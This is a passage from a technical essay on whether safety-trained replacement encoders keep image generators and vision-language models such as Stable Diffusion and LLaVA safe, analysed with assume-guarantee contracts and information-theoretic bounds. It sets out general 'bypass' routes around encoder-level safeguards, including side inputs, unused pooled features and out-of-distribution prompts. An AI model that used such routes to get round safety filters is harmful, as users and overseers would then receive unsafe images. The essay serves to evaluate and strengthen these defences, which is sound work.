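# Do the safety properties of a replacement encoder hold once it feeds an image generator or captioning model?

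## Encoders, generators and what passes between them

An encoder is a neural network that turns text or an image into features, which are vectors, or lists of numbers. Many systems that draw pictures from written prompts or write captions for pictures consist of an encoder and a generator, a second and usually larger network that turns the features into the image or caption. Because the two parts are separate, a developer can replace the encoder with another.

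Several research groups have trained replacement encoders to have safety properties. Some of these encoders give a violent or sexual prompt nearly the same features as a harmless one. Others give an input nearly the same features after an attacker has tampered with it as before. Researchers can check these properties on the encoder alone, without generating images or captions. Whether the properties hold in the complete system's output depends on how its parts fit together, which this section describes.

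### CLIP and cosine similarity

The encoder in most of this research is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. At each training step, the encoders produced one vector for each image and one for each text in a batch of N image-text pairs. Of the N² possible pairings of an image with a text, only N are right. Training changes the weights of both encoders so that the right pairings get high similarity scores and the wrong ones get low scores. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion wrong pairings.

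The score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The vectors u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) both have length 5. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives 12 + 12 = 24, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The vector (−4, 3) is at a right angle to u and has similarity 0 with it. Length does not affect similarity: (30, 40) has a similarity of exactly 1 with (3, 4), although the two points are 45 units apart. This is harmless inside CLIP, which scales every vector to length 1 before comparing, but the generators described below don't do this scaling, so length can matter there.

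### Pooled embedding and token features

CLIP's text encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker at the beginning and another at the end. This sequence then passes through a transformer, a network whose layers let each position draw on information from other positions. In CLIP's text encoder, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The encoder outputs one vector per position, and these vectors are called token features.

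To compare text with images, CLIP uses only the vector at the end marker, the one position that can draw on the whole text. CLIP normalises this vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce the pooled embedding. The image encoder works in much the same way when it is a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into square patches and adds one extra position, the class token. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes both sides in one notation, in which the end marker and the class token each supply a vector and a projection matrix maps each vector into the shared space. The vectors for the patches are the token features of the image.

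CLIP's training loss uses only the pooled embeddings, so token features change during training only because the pooled embedding depends on them. Measuring cosine similarity between pooled embeddings compares just one vector per input, and several of the most widely used generators never receive that vector.

### From a prompt to an image

Stable Diffusion is a family of openly available image generators based on *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Each is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. The denoiser, the network that removes the noise, works on a compressed version of the picture. In version 1, a 512 by 512 pixel picture corresponds to a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell.

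When a user types "a dog on a beach" into Stable Diffusion v1-1, a tokenizer splits the prompt and a CLIP text encoder turns it into token features, each a vector of 768 numbers. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* specifies that the denoiser receives the text encoder's non-pooled output, so the pooled embedding is not used.

The features enter through cross-attention layers, which compute

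$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Here Q (the queries) comes from the half-finished picture, while K (the keys) and V (the values) come from the token features. A separate learned matrix produces each one. For every place in the picture, the layer scores that place's query against the key of every token, and the fixed number d keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer returns the weighted average of the values. With two tokens and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so that place takes most of its information from the first token.

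The same toy case shows why length matters. If a new encoder's features point in exactly the old directions but are twice as long, each feature has a cosine similarity of 1 with its old counterpart. Yet the scores are now 4 and 0, the weights shift to about 0.98 and 0.02, and the values double. A full description of the interface, meaning what passes from encoder to generator, has to include the layer, shape and scale of the features.

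At every step the denoiser makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt (ε_c) and one without (ε_0), and combines them into ε_0 + w(ε_c − ε_0), where w is the guidance scale. The example code on CompVis' model card sets w to 7.5, which multiplies the difference between the two estimates by 7.5, along with any error that a new encoder introduces into that difference. After the last step a decoder turns the grid into a picture. Because the process begins with random noise, one prompt can produce many different pictures, so a single harmless picture is weak evidence that the prompt is safe.

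SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1, combines that model's CLIP text encoder with a bigger one from OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023). It takes the token features from the second-to-last layer of each encoder and joins them end to end, which gives 2,048 numbers per token, 768 from the older encoder and 1,280 from the OpenCLIP encoder. SDXL also feeds the denoiser a pooled embedding, which comes only from the OpenCLIP encoder. A developer who replaces just the older encoder therefore leaves well over half of each token's numbers, and the whole pooled embedding, unchanged.

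Text need not be the only way in. An image-prompt adapter lets a user steer a diffusion model with a picture. In the version that Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, built for Stable Diffusion, a CLIP image encoder produces a pooled embedding of the user's picture, and a small trained network expands it into four vectors. These go through cross-attention layers of their own, with new key and value matrices K′ and V′. The adapter then adds the two results:

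$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V+\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V'$$

The first term carries the text and the second carries the picture. A new text encoder changes only the keys and values in the first term, so the picture can still influence the generator through the second. This is also a case where the generator's side receives exactly the pooled embedding.

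### From an image to a caption

LLaVA is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes pictures as input. Liu, Li and colleagues built it in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) from a CLIP image encoder, the language model Vicuna and a single matrix between them. The matrix, or projection layer, converts each image feature into a vector of the size that Vicuna uses for words. LLaVA-1.5, their improved version in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats the arrangement as a minimal template for such models.

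LLaVA-1.5 first resizes a picture to 336 by 336 pixels. The image encoder divides it into 576 patches and computes a vector for each. The default setting in Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation takes these vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer. The code of vLLM, a program for running language models, shows that the default also leaves out one position, the class token, so the pooled embedding never reaches the language model. The projection layer converts the 576 patch vectors into "visual tokens". *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) explains that the visual tokens and the user's typed question then form one sequence, from which the language model writes its caption or answer token by token. The typed question does not pass through CLIP.

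### Why a swap can work

A swap means replacing the encoder while leaving the generator's weights unchanged. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, loads the tokenizer, text encoder and image decoder as separate objects, so replacing one takes only a few lines of code. The new encoder's features must match the generator's input shape. Stable Diffusion 1 takes 768 numbers per token and Stable Diffusion 2 takes 1,024, so their text encoders are not interchangeable.

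The right shape is far from enough, though, because everything downstream of the encoder was fitted to one encoder's features. Stable Diffusion 1 was trained with its text encoder frozen, so the denoiser adapted to that particular encoder's outputs. LLaVA's image encoder was also frozen during training, which first updated only the projection layer, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then the projection layer and the language model together.

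If every vector in the earlier example is rotated by 90 degrees, (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3) and (4, 3) becomes (−3, 4), but the similarity between the two is still 0.96. A CLIP model with both encoders rotated this way would match texts to images exactly as well as before. But each new vector is at a right angle to the old one, so a generator with matrices fitted to the old directions would produce useless output. A replacement encoder must therefore also stay close to the old encoder on ordinary inputs. How close depends on the generator, and cosine similarity alone cannot determine it. Ye and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why earlier adapters did poorly. The diffusion model's key and value matrices had adapted to text features, and image features did not fit them well.

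Developers of replacement encoders build this closeness into training. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) uses redirection, which means training an encoder to map unsafe input to the features of a similar safe input. It also trains the encoder to keep the features of safe inputs near their old positions. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) trains its encoder to keep the features of a slightly misspelled text near those that the original encoder gave the correct text. A quite different encoder can also be used, but the generator then needs more training. When the developers of LLaVA-1.5 moved to a higher-resolution CLIP encoder, they trained the projection layer and language model again, so this was not a swap in the sense used here.

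Replacing the encoder does not change what the generator learned from its own training data. Stable Diffusion 1's training data contained adult material, according to its model card. A denoiser that could generate such material before the swap can still do so afterwards if it receives features that represent it.

### Three kinds of claim about an encoder

"This encoder is safe" can mean quite different things, even before anyone connects a generator.

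The weakest version is a *measured rate*. A researcher runs the encoder on a collection of unsafe texts, uses each text to retrieve the most similar picture from a database, and counts how many of those pictures are unsafe. The rate depends on the collection and on the program or person that decides what counts as unsafe. It also has a margin of error, since a true failure rate of about 0.3% could still produce zero failures on 1,000 randomly chosen texts. The rate applies only to texts like those in the collection, which may be unlike what a determined user would type.

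*Robustness under a named attack* deals with such a user more directly. The researcher uses a search procedure to look for the most damaging small change to each input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, for example, test text encoders with Charmer, an attack limited to altering one character, and image encoders with attacks that shift each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range. The damage found is only a lower limit on the damage possible, because a better search may find more.

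A *proved bound* removes the dependence on any particular search. It is a theorem of the form

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ within distance }r\text{ of }x$$

where f is the encoder. No attack that stays within r can move the features by more than ε, however clever it is. For changes larger than r, the theorem gives nothing. It also covers only the features that f stands for in the proof, which may or may not be the ones a given generator receives.

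All three are encoder-level claims, meaning they are about f(x). A user of the finished system gets g(f(x), s), where g is the generator and s is everything else that goes into it: the random noise, a second text encoder, an image prompt, a typed question. A system-level property is a property of that final image or text. The problem is to find the conditions on f, g and s under which an encoder-level claim implies a system-level property, and to check whether existing systems meet them.

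## Assume-guarantee reasoning applied to an encoder and its generator

Software engineers face the same problem with ordinary programs. They can check each component, but they want to know something about the whole system. Checking the whole system directly soon becomes impractical because the components' state counts multiply. Two components with a thousand states each can have a million combined states. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids this by checking each component separately, under an explicit assumption about the rest of the system. Dardik and Kang (2025) used this approach in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* to verify a protocol for database servers at MongoDB that existing automatic methods could not verify.

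### The two-component rule

The basic statement in this method is the triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, where M is a component, A is an assumption about its surroundings, and P is a property that the whole system should have. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013) defines the triple as true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P, so a true triple does not guarantee P in systems that violate A.

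Let f be the encoder, g the generator and P the system-level property "no output is unsafe". A is then a condition on the features, such as "the features lie within distance ε of those that the original encoder gives some harmless prompt". The simplest rule for two components becomes

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\; g\;\langle P\rangle \qquad \langle \mathrm{true}\rangle\; f\;\langle A\rangle}{\langle \mathrm{true}\rangle\; f\,\|\,g\;\langle P\rangle}$$

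The statements above the line are premises, and the one below it is the conclusion. Here "true" means nothing is assumed, and f ∥ g is the encoder connected to the generator. The generator premise, ⟨A⟩ g ⟨P⟩, means the output is safe whenever the features satisfy A. The encoder premise, ⟨true⟩ f ⟨A⟩, means the features satisfy A whatever the user types.

The rule is sound. The encoder premise holds in any surroundings, so A still holds after a developer connects the generator. By the generator premise, any system that contains g and satisfies A also satisfies P, so the combined system satisfies P. The argument does not depend on how the components work internally, so it is as valid for neural networks as for database servers.

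Even a proven claim about an encoder can supply only the encoder premise. Suppose a feature is a single number, and a generator draws a weapon whenever that number is above 0.6. A developer proves that a new encoder never emits a number above 0.7. The proof is correct, but a prompt encoded as 0.65 still produces a weapon. A proven limit of 0.5 would have been enough. Studying the encoder alone cannot show which limit is enough, because the 0.6 threshold is a property of the generator.

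Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu also show that the rule is complete, meaning that if the combined system is safe, some A makes both premises true. A can always be "the features are exactly those that this encoder emits". The encoder premise is then trivial, but checking the generator premise amounts to testing the complete system. To be useful, A has to be much simpler than the encoder and still strict enough to keep the generator's output safe.

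For a simple downstream component, engineers can compute the best choice of A, called the *weakest assumption*, which an encoder satisfies exactly when the combined system is safe. In the toy case it is "at most 0.6". *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes weakest assumptions for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network, TaxiNet, estimates from camera pictures how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how much it has turned. The analysis leaves out the network and allows its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. In the coarsest model, the controller and aircraft together have 99 states, and the weakest assumption has 7. The finest model has 92,709 states, and its weakest assumption has 301, which a laptop computed in 82 seconds.

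The result permits some errors. If the aircraft is well off the centre line and has turned by more than about 12 degrees, the network can safely estimate that it is near the line, as long as the estimated heading is roughly right. But the researchers considered it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet always satisfies the assumption, and proposed monitoring its estimates during operation instead.

The premise about an image generator can't be proved in practice either. The weakest assumption would be the set of all features from which the denoiser makes a safe picture for every starting noise. The algorithm in the taxiway study needs a finite model of the downstream component that lists every state and transition, and a diffusion model is far too large for that.

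### Contracts and refinement

Engineers often write a component's obligations as a contract, a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. Under the standard definitions, summarised in *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), a component fulfils the contract if G holds in every environment that satisfies A, regardless of how the component behaves in other environments.

Replacing one component with another raises the question of when a new contract can stand in for an old one. The formal answer is refinement:

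$$C_{\text{new}}\preceq C_{\text{old}}\iff A_{\text{new}}\supseteq A_{\text{old}}\ \text{ and }\ G_{\text{new}}\subseteq G_{\text{old}}$$

Here A is the set of situations in which the component has to work, and G is the set of behaviours that count as correct. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008) explain in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* that a refined contract assumes less and guarantees more. *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (2023) describes refinement as the formal version of substitution.

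For a swapped encoder, assuming less means working on at least the inputs that the old encoder handled. If the old encoder accepted any text and the new one's developers vouch only for caption-like English sentences, the new contract assumes more and the swap is not a refinement. Guaranteeing more means that everything the generator relied on still holds, including the shape and scale of the features and their positions for ordinary prompts. The shape is easy to match, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that an error can satisfy the syntax of an interface and still invalidate everything computed from it. The rotated CLIP features in the previous section are an example.

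One difficulty in applying assume-guarantee reasoning to CLIP is that CLIP came without a contract. No document lists the regularities in its features that Stable Diffusion's denoiser came to rely on. Keeping the replacement encoder's features close to CLIP's on ordinary prompts substitutes for such a list.

The other difficulty is that a safety swap deliberately breaks the old guarantee. After redirection, a violent prompt no longer gets features that represent violence, so the new encoder can meet the old contract only for ordinary prompts. Zheng and colleagues point out that engineers may not need to re-verify a complete system after updating a component if the new component meets the same contracts and interface obligations. For an encoder swap, this supports the expectation that ordinary prompts will still produce pictures that look right. It doesn't apply to unsafe prompts, which were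 the reason for the swap.

Contract theory also has an operation for designing a replacement, called the *quotient*. It takes a requirement for the whole system and a contract for the component already in place, and gives the contract that the missing component has to fulfil. Incer and colleagues built a tool that computes it for contracts made of linear inequalities. To replace an encoder this way, one would start from the requirement "safe images" and the generator's contract, then derive what the encoder has to guarantee. In redirection, the developer instead starts by picking a property of the features that seems likely to help, trains an encoder to have it, and then connects a generator that has no written contract.

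### A worked example with failure rates

Neither premise is likely to hold without exception, so in practice each becomes a rate. Suppose that an encoder's features satisfy A on 95% of unsafe prompts. Suppose also that, among the prompts whose features satisfy A, the generator's output is safe 98% of the time. In the worst case, all of the 5% of prompts that miss A give unsafe outputs, and so do 2% of the other 95%:

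$$P(\text{unsafe})\le 0.05+0.95\times 0.02=0.069$$

At most 6.9% of the outputs for unsafe prompts are unsafe. The true share may be lower, because features that do not satisfy A can still produce a harmless picture. Covering harmless prompts requires a separate bound, because they can also produce unsafe pictures.

The combined system's failure rate can't be bounded without knowing q, the generator's failure rate on features that satisfy A. With an encoder that succeeds 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.95q, and q could be anything up to 1. Improving the encoder doesn't solve this. If q is 50%, raising the encoder's success rate from 95% to 99.9% lowers the bound only from 52.5% to 50.05%.

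General rules for combining contracts give nearly the same result. Delahaye and Caillaud prove that the success rates multiply under certain conditions, which gives 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, or again 6.9% failures. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a tool that combines proofs with tests, adds the two rates and subtracts 1, which gives 0.95 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.93, or 7% failures. The results differ because ScenicProver counts a contract as satisfied whenever its assumption fails, so the 2% is a share of all runs, not just of those that satisfy A.

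Delahaye and Caillaud do not allow two contracts to be combined if one treats an input as random, with a fixed probability distribution, while the other contract's component controls that input. Using a generator's failure rate measured with the *old* encoder's features violates this condition, because the rate depends on how often each kind of feature occurs, and the new encoder determines that after the swap.

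For example, the features that satisfy A might fall into two regions, one where the generator never fails and one where it fails 40% of the time. If 5% of the old encoder's features that satisfy A fall in the second region, the measured failure rate is 0.05 × 40% = 2%. If the new encoder puts half of its features that satisfy A there, the rate is 20% and the bound rises from 6.9% to 24%, even though A and the generator are unchanged. Redirection makes such a shift likely because it moves features to places where the old encoder did not put them for the same prompts. The 98% therefore has to be measured on features that the new encoder emits in response to unsafe prompts.

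Sampling error also raises the bound. If the 95% comes from 100 prompts, the standard interval that Vin and colleagues use puts the true rate at only about 90% or higher, with 95% confidence. Likewise, 98 safe outputs in 100 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Together, these raise the bound from 6.9% to about 16%. If the tests are independent, their confidence levels multiply, so confidence in the 16% bound is only about 90%.

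### Four ways the inference fails

A bypass is any route by which the system can produce unsafe output even though the encoder-level claim is true. Repeating the encoder's own tests can't reveal a bypass, because the encoder is doing what its developers claimed. Under the two-component rule, a bypass can occur in four ways.

The generator premise can be false, meaning that some features satisfy A but still lead to an unsafe picture. If A is "close to the features of a harmless prompt", features within the permitted distance may still carry some of the unsafe content. The harmless prompt itself may also produce an unsafe picture. For example, a denoiser trained on adult material may draw "a woman on a beach" naked for some starting noises.

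The guarantee can also concern features that the generator never uses. For example, the encoder may satisfy a condition on the pooled embedding, while the generator's safety depends on a condition on the token features. Both conditions may hold, but the rule does not apply because it requires the *same* A in both premises. Stable Diffusion 1 uses only the token features, which can be quite different for two prompts with nearly equal pooled embeddings.

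Unsafe content may reach the generator by a route that bypasses the new encoder. The output is g(f(x), s), so the generator premise has to hold for every s that a user can supply, including image prompts and typed questions. Giving each route its own safe encoder may not be enough, since a harmless text and a harmless picture can be objectionable together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result for software agents, showing that two agents can reach a forbidden goal by combining their capabilities even when neither can reach it alone. This is consistent with the two-component rule, which includes a premise about what the generator does with everything it receives. Separate checks on the inputs do not test that premise.

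Finally, the inputs can differ from those that the developers assumed. In the rule, the encoder premise begins with "true", so it covers anything a user might type, but the evidence usually covers fewer inputs. A rate measured on a test collection supports a premise of the form ⟨X⟩ f ⟨A⟩, where X is "the prompt resembles those in the collection". For a proved bound, X might be "the change to the input is no larger than r". The conclusion then holds only for inputs that satisfy X, and a user who wants unsafe pictures has a reason to try prompts that don't.

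### Contracts in systems that contain neural networks

Contracts of this kind are used mainly in vehicles and aircraft. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) analyzes the example of a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that if the perception network outputs the label "red", the speed reaches zero within three seconds. The network's contract is a list of regions in the space of images. For each region, a solver proves that the network gives every image within distance r of a central image the same label as the central image. If a picture of a red light lies in a region labelled "red", the two contracts together imply that the car stops.

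The car example is an illustration without measurements, but the researchers did carry out the region proofs on a collision-avoidance network for drones. This network takes five numbers, such as the distance and angle of the other aircraft, and has 300 hidden nodes. Starting from 2,662,704 inputs with known correct answers, they proved 177 regions safe. They ruled out every wrong answer in 125 of these regions, but only particular wrong answers in the other 52. They describe the resulting evidence as conditional. The contracts imply nothing about inputs outside all the regions, so the system needs a guard that detects such inputs and takes some fail-safe action.

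The braking argument is easier to make than one about an image generator, for two reasons. First, the interface consists of labels with plain meanings, so an engineer can write "if the label is red" and know what it refers to. Zheng and colleagues recommend building such interfaces because safety requirements are about objects and their relations rather than a network's internal vectors. CLIP's features carry no such labels. Second, the downstream part is conventional braking machinery that engineers know how to analyse, whereas the part downstream of CLIP is another neural network.

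Vin and colleagues used ScenicProver to compute system-level figures from a mixture of proofs, tests and assumptions. In their first case study, an emergency braking system must keep a car at least a minimum distance from the car ahead. It takes the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned model. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the median is accurate whatever the camera estimates, because at least two of the three estimates are accurate. The researchers proved this with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

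The proof covered 35% of the simulated scenes, which left the whole testing budget for the other 65%. After eight hours of simulation, the researchers could show that the system keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, at 99.8% confidence. Testing the system as a single unit for the same time gave 91.55%. With contracts, 15 minutes of simulation was enough to exceed that figure. In the second case study, a drone had to fly along a wall in wind, and the proof covered 53% of the scenes. After eight hours, the lower bounds were 99.81% with contracts and 99.61% without, both at 99.9% confidence.

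These gains depend on strong assumptions. Vin and colleagues took the sensor guarantees as given, as if a manufacturer had supplied them, and their results apply to the simulator, not to a real road. The braking study also used no neural network; its simulated camera reports the true distance plus a small random error. The case studies are good evidence that contracts can reduce testing, but weak evidence about contracts for neural networks. Complete proofs of systems with neural components are rare. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) mentions only one earlier attempt to build such a proof from separate components.

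In the braking study, the proof removed the need to test some of the scenes because the steps after the sensors also had proofs or accepted assumptions behind them. A proved guarantee for an encoder would not reduce testing in the same way by itself, because a bound on the encoder's features, however tight, leaves the generator's behaviour on those features untested.

### Can anyone specify a safe image?

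All of this assumes that someone can write down P, and for images there is a well-known objection to that assumption. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that stating formally that a self-driving car has detected every pedestrian in an image requires determining from the pixels where the pedestrians are. Anyone who could do that without mistakes would already have solved the problem that the verification was about. Similarly, a formal definition of "unsafe" over grids of pixels would amount to a perfect detector of unsafe pictures, and a developer who had one could block the bad outputs and leave the encoder alone.

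*CAMUS* uses simulated scenes because the rendering software already has a record of where each pedestrian is. A diffusion model has no such record, since it starts from noise and a prompt.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proposes instead that engineers specify the behaviour of the entire system precisely and that of the learned component only roughly. It also recommends quantitative specifications, which measure how well a system does rather than only whether it passes. Specifying the entire system works well for cars, because "no collision" is precise even if "pedestrian" is not. It helps much less with image generators, because the system's output is the picture itself, which remains just as hard to specify.

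The second suggestion is more useful here, and *C-SafeGen* (2026) applies it to language models. A classifier sorts outputs into risk levels, and the risk is the probability that the model generates an unsafe output under given settings. The method computes an upper bound on this risk with high confidence, or finds settings that keep it below a tolerated level r. For images, P would become "the classifier flags at most a fraction r of the outputs". This property is measurable, and the calculation that gave 6.9% applies to it unchanged.

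The bound then limits the rate of flagged images, which can differ from the rate of unsafe ones. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three image classifiers with the consensus of two people who labelled 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with them on 59.0% of the images, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5%, and the Moderation API on 89.2%, which leaves 43 images (10.8%) on which even the best classifier disagreed with them. If all 43 were unsafe images that the API missed, and it missed the same share of another system's output, a bound of 6.9% on flagged images would allow up to 17.7% unsafe ones. If all 43 were false alarms, the bound on unsafe images would still be 6.9%.

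The choice of classifier is therefore part of the property, and any claim about safe output has to name the classifier and the tolerated rate. Better classifiers can narrow the gap only so far, because people also disagree about which images are unsafe. The two annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.786, where 1 is perfect. If each had called half of the images unsafe, they would have agreed on about 89% before discussing their differences, which is roughly how often the best classifier matched their consensus.

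## Guarantees proved for an encoder's features

A theorem about an encoder's features avoids the weaknesses of a measured rate, provided its conditions hold. Some theorems go beyond the encoder premise of the assume-guarantee rule and have consequences for the model that receives the features. Those consequences depend on the type of model, and the most useful theorems mostly cover models much simpler than an image generator.

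### Removing information from the features

Suppose an encoder could delete every trace of whether a prompt was unsafe. Let C be that fact about the prompt, F the features and Y the final picture. Mutual information measures how much F reveals about C:

$$I(C;F)=H(C)-H(C\mid F)$$

H(C) is the uncertainty about C before seeing the features, and H(C | F) is the uncertainty after seeing them. If half of all prompts are unsafe, H(C) is 1 bit. Features then carry 1 bit about C if they fully determine whether a prompt is unsafe, and 0 bits if their distribution is the same for safe and unsafe prompts.

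The data processing inequality is a basic theorem of information theory. If Y depends on the prompt only through F, then

$$I(C;Y)\le I(C;F)$$

The generator computes Y from F and random noise independent of the prompt, so seeing Y adds nothing about C for someone who already has F. F and Y together therefore carry exactly I(C;F) of information about C, and Y alone cannot carry more than that.

This argument holds however the generator works, whether it is a single matrix, a diffusion model, or a network that an attacker trained to defeat the encoder. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, start from this inequality, which means that no downstream model can leak a concept if even an unrestricted predictor can't find it in the features.

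The inequality still does not guarantee safe output, because it limits what the picture reveals about the prompt, while safety depends on what the picture shows. When I(C;F) is zero, unsafe and harmless prompts lead to unsafe pictures at the same rate, but that rate could be zero or one in three. For example, suppose an encoder ignores the user and always emits the features of "a woman on a beach", so its features carry no information about the prompt. A denoiser trained on adult material could still, because of its own weights, draw a naked woman for 5% of starting noises. A user who tries 100 times would then have a 99.4% chance of getting at least one such picture.

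In a diffusion model, the noise can affect the picture about as much as the caption does. *Pictura* (2026), a paper on generating images from brush strokes, includes a comparison with a diffusion model that makes 256 by 256 pixel pictures. Changing only the caption altered the picture by an average of 0.124, measured as the mean absolute difference, while changing only the noise altered it by 0.122.

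The condition that Y depends on the prompt only through F also fails whenever the prompt can reach the generator another way, such as through SDXL's other text encoder or the question typed into LLaVA.

Even without a second route, real encoders don't come close to removing all information about whether a prompt is unsafe. Suppose an encoder gives every harmless prompt the feature 0.500 and every unsafe one 0.501. The feature still carries the full bit, and a generator that responds steeply around 0.5 could produce quite different outputs for the two. Redirection brings the features of unsafe prompts close to those of harmless ones, but closeness alone doesn't tighten the bound the inequality gives.

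### Hiding a concept from linear predictors

A weaker requirement is that *simple* predictors cannot find the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues study this for log-linear predictors, which add up the feature's entries with fixed weights and turn the total into a probability. Researchers often use these predictors to test whether features contain a concept, and several methods for erasing a concept aim to make them fail.

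Their definition replaces mutual information with a version that depends on a family V of permitted predictors:

$$I_V(F\to C)=H_V(C)-H_V(C\mid F)$$

Here H_V(C | F) is the lowest average log loss (a penalty for giving the truth a low probability) that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees the features. H_V(C) is the lowest average log loss without them. The features are ε-guarded against V if H_V(C) − H_V(C | F) is below ε. When V is the log-linear family, this property is called log-linear guardedness.

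The data processing inequality fails for this quantity because a downstream model can do a computation that no predictor in V can do, and output the result in a form that a predictor in V can use.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the concept C stays hidden for one kind of downstream model, a linear classifier with two labels. The proof assumes that C has two values and that the predictors of C are "discretized" log-linear models, which can output only the probabilities δ and 1 − δ. If these predictors get less than ε of information about C from the features, they also get less than ε from the classifier's labels.

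To see why, suppose someone could predict C from the labels better than that. Each label comes from comparing a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and the predictor turns the label into one of two probabilities. Together, these steps form a discretized log-linear predictor on the features. That predictor would gain at least ε, which the guard rules out.

The argument fails with more than two labels, as an example with four points shows. Suppose the features have two entries, and the encoder outputs the four vectors below equally often. A downstream classifier has four labels with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). It scores each label by the dot product of its weight vector with the features and picks the label with the highest score.

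| Features | Prompt | Scores for labels 1 to 4 | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | unsafe | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | harmless | 0, 2, 0, −2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | unsafe | −2, 0, 2, 0 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | harmless | 0, −2, 0, 2 | 4 |

No ordinary log-linear predictor can extract information about C from these features. Each point and its opposite are either both unsafe or both harmless, so a weight vector and its negative have the same average loss. Because that loss is a convex function of the weights, a weight of zero does at least as well as either. The best prediction is therefore 50% for every point. However, the chosen label determines C exactly, since odd labels mean unsafe and even labels mean harmless. Ravfogel and colleagues prove more generally that if straight cuts can divide the features into regions with one value of C in each, then some classifier with enough labels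 reveals nearly the whole bit.

The same points also show why the theorem for two labels requires features to be guarded against discretized predictors, not just ordinary log-linear ones. A two-label classifier that answers 1 only when the two entries add up to more than 1 gives that answer only for the point (1, 1). An answer of 1 means that the prompt was certainly unsafe, and an answer of 0 lowers the chance that it was unsafe from one half to one third. The classifier leaks about 0.31 bits from features from which log-linear predictors get no information. The theorem still holds because the four points are not guarded against discretized predictors, one of which can classify three of the four correctly.

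A companion result uses accuracy instead of log loss. If half the inputs have the concept and linear predictors of the concept beat chance by less than 2 percentage points, then the rate at which a two-label linear classifier outputs "yes" differs by at most 4 points between inputs with and without the concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They took features from BERT, a text encoder, and applied an erasure method designed to stop log-linear models from predicting gender. Ordinary two-label profession classifiers then leaked little about gender. But when the researchers trained a classifier specifically to leak gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover it perfectly. They therefore proved that such classifiers exist, but did not show that normal training produces them.

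A vision-language model picks each word of a caption from tens of thousands of tokens, so the two-label case doesn't cover it. A language model's last layer computes scores that are linear in the features, but choosing the highest of many scores is nonlinear. This is a problem for an earlier argument, mentioned by Ravfogel and colleagues, that the layer could not recover an erased concept because it is linear. A diffusion model also has nonlinear softmax operations throughout its cross-attention layers. A generator may therefore still recover "unsafe" from an encoder's features when a linear test finds no trace of it.

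### From robust features to a robust linear predictor

Adversarial robustness requires less than erasing a concept, because the features only have to stay nearly the same when an attacker makes a small change to the input. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) prove how much of this robustness carries over to a linear predictor, a single matrix W that turns the features f(x) into one score per class.

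Let 𝓛 be the predictor's average loss on normal inputs, and 𝓛_adv its average loss when an attacker makes the worst possible change δ of size less than r to each input. For n inputs drawn at random, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

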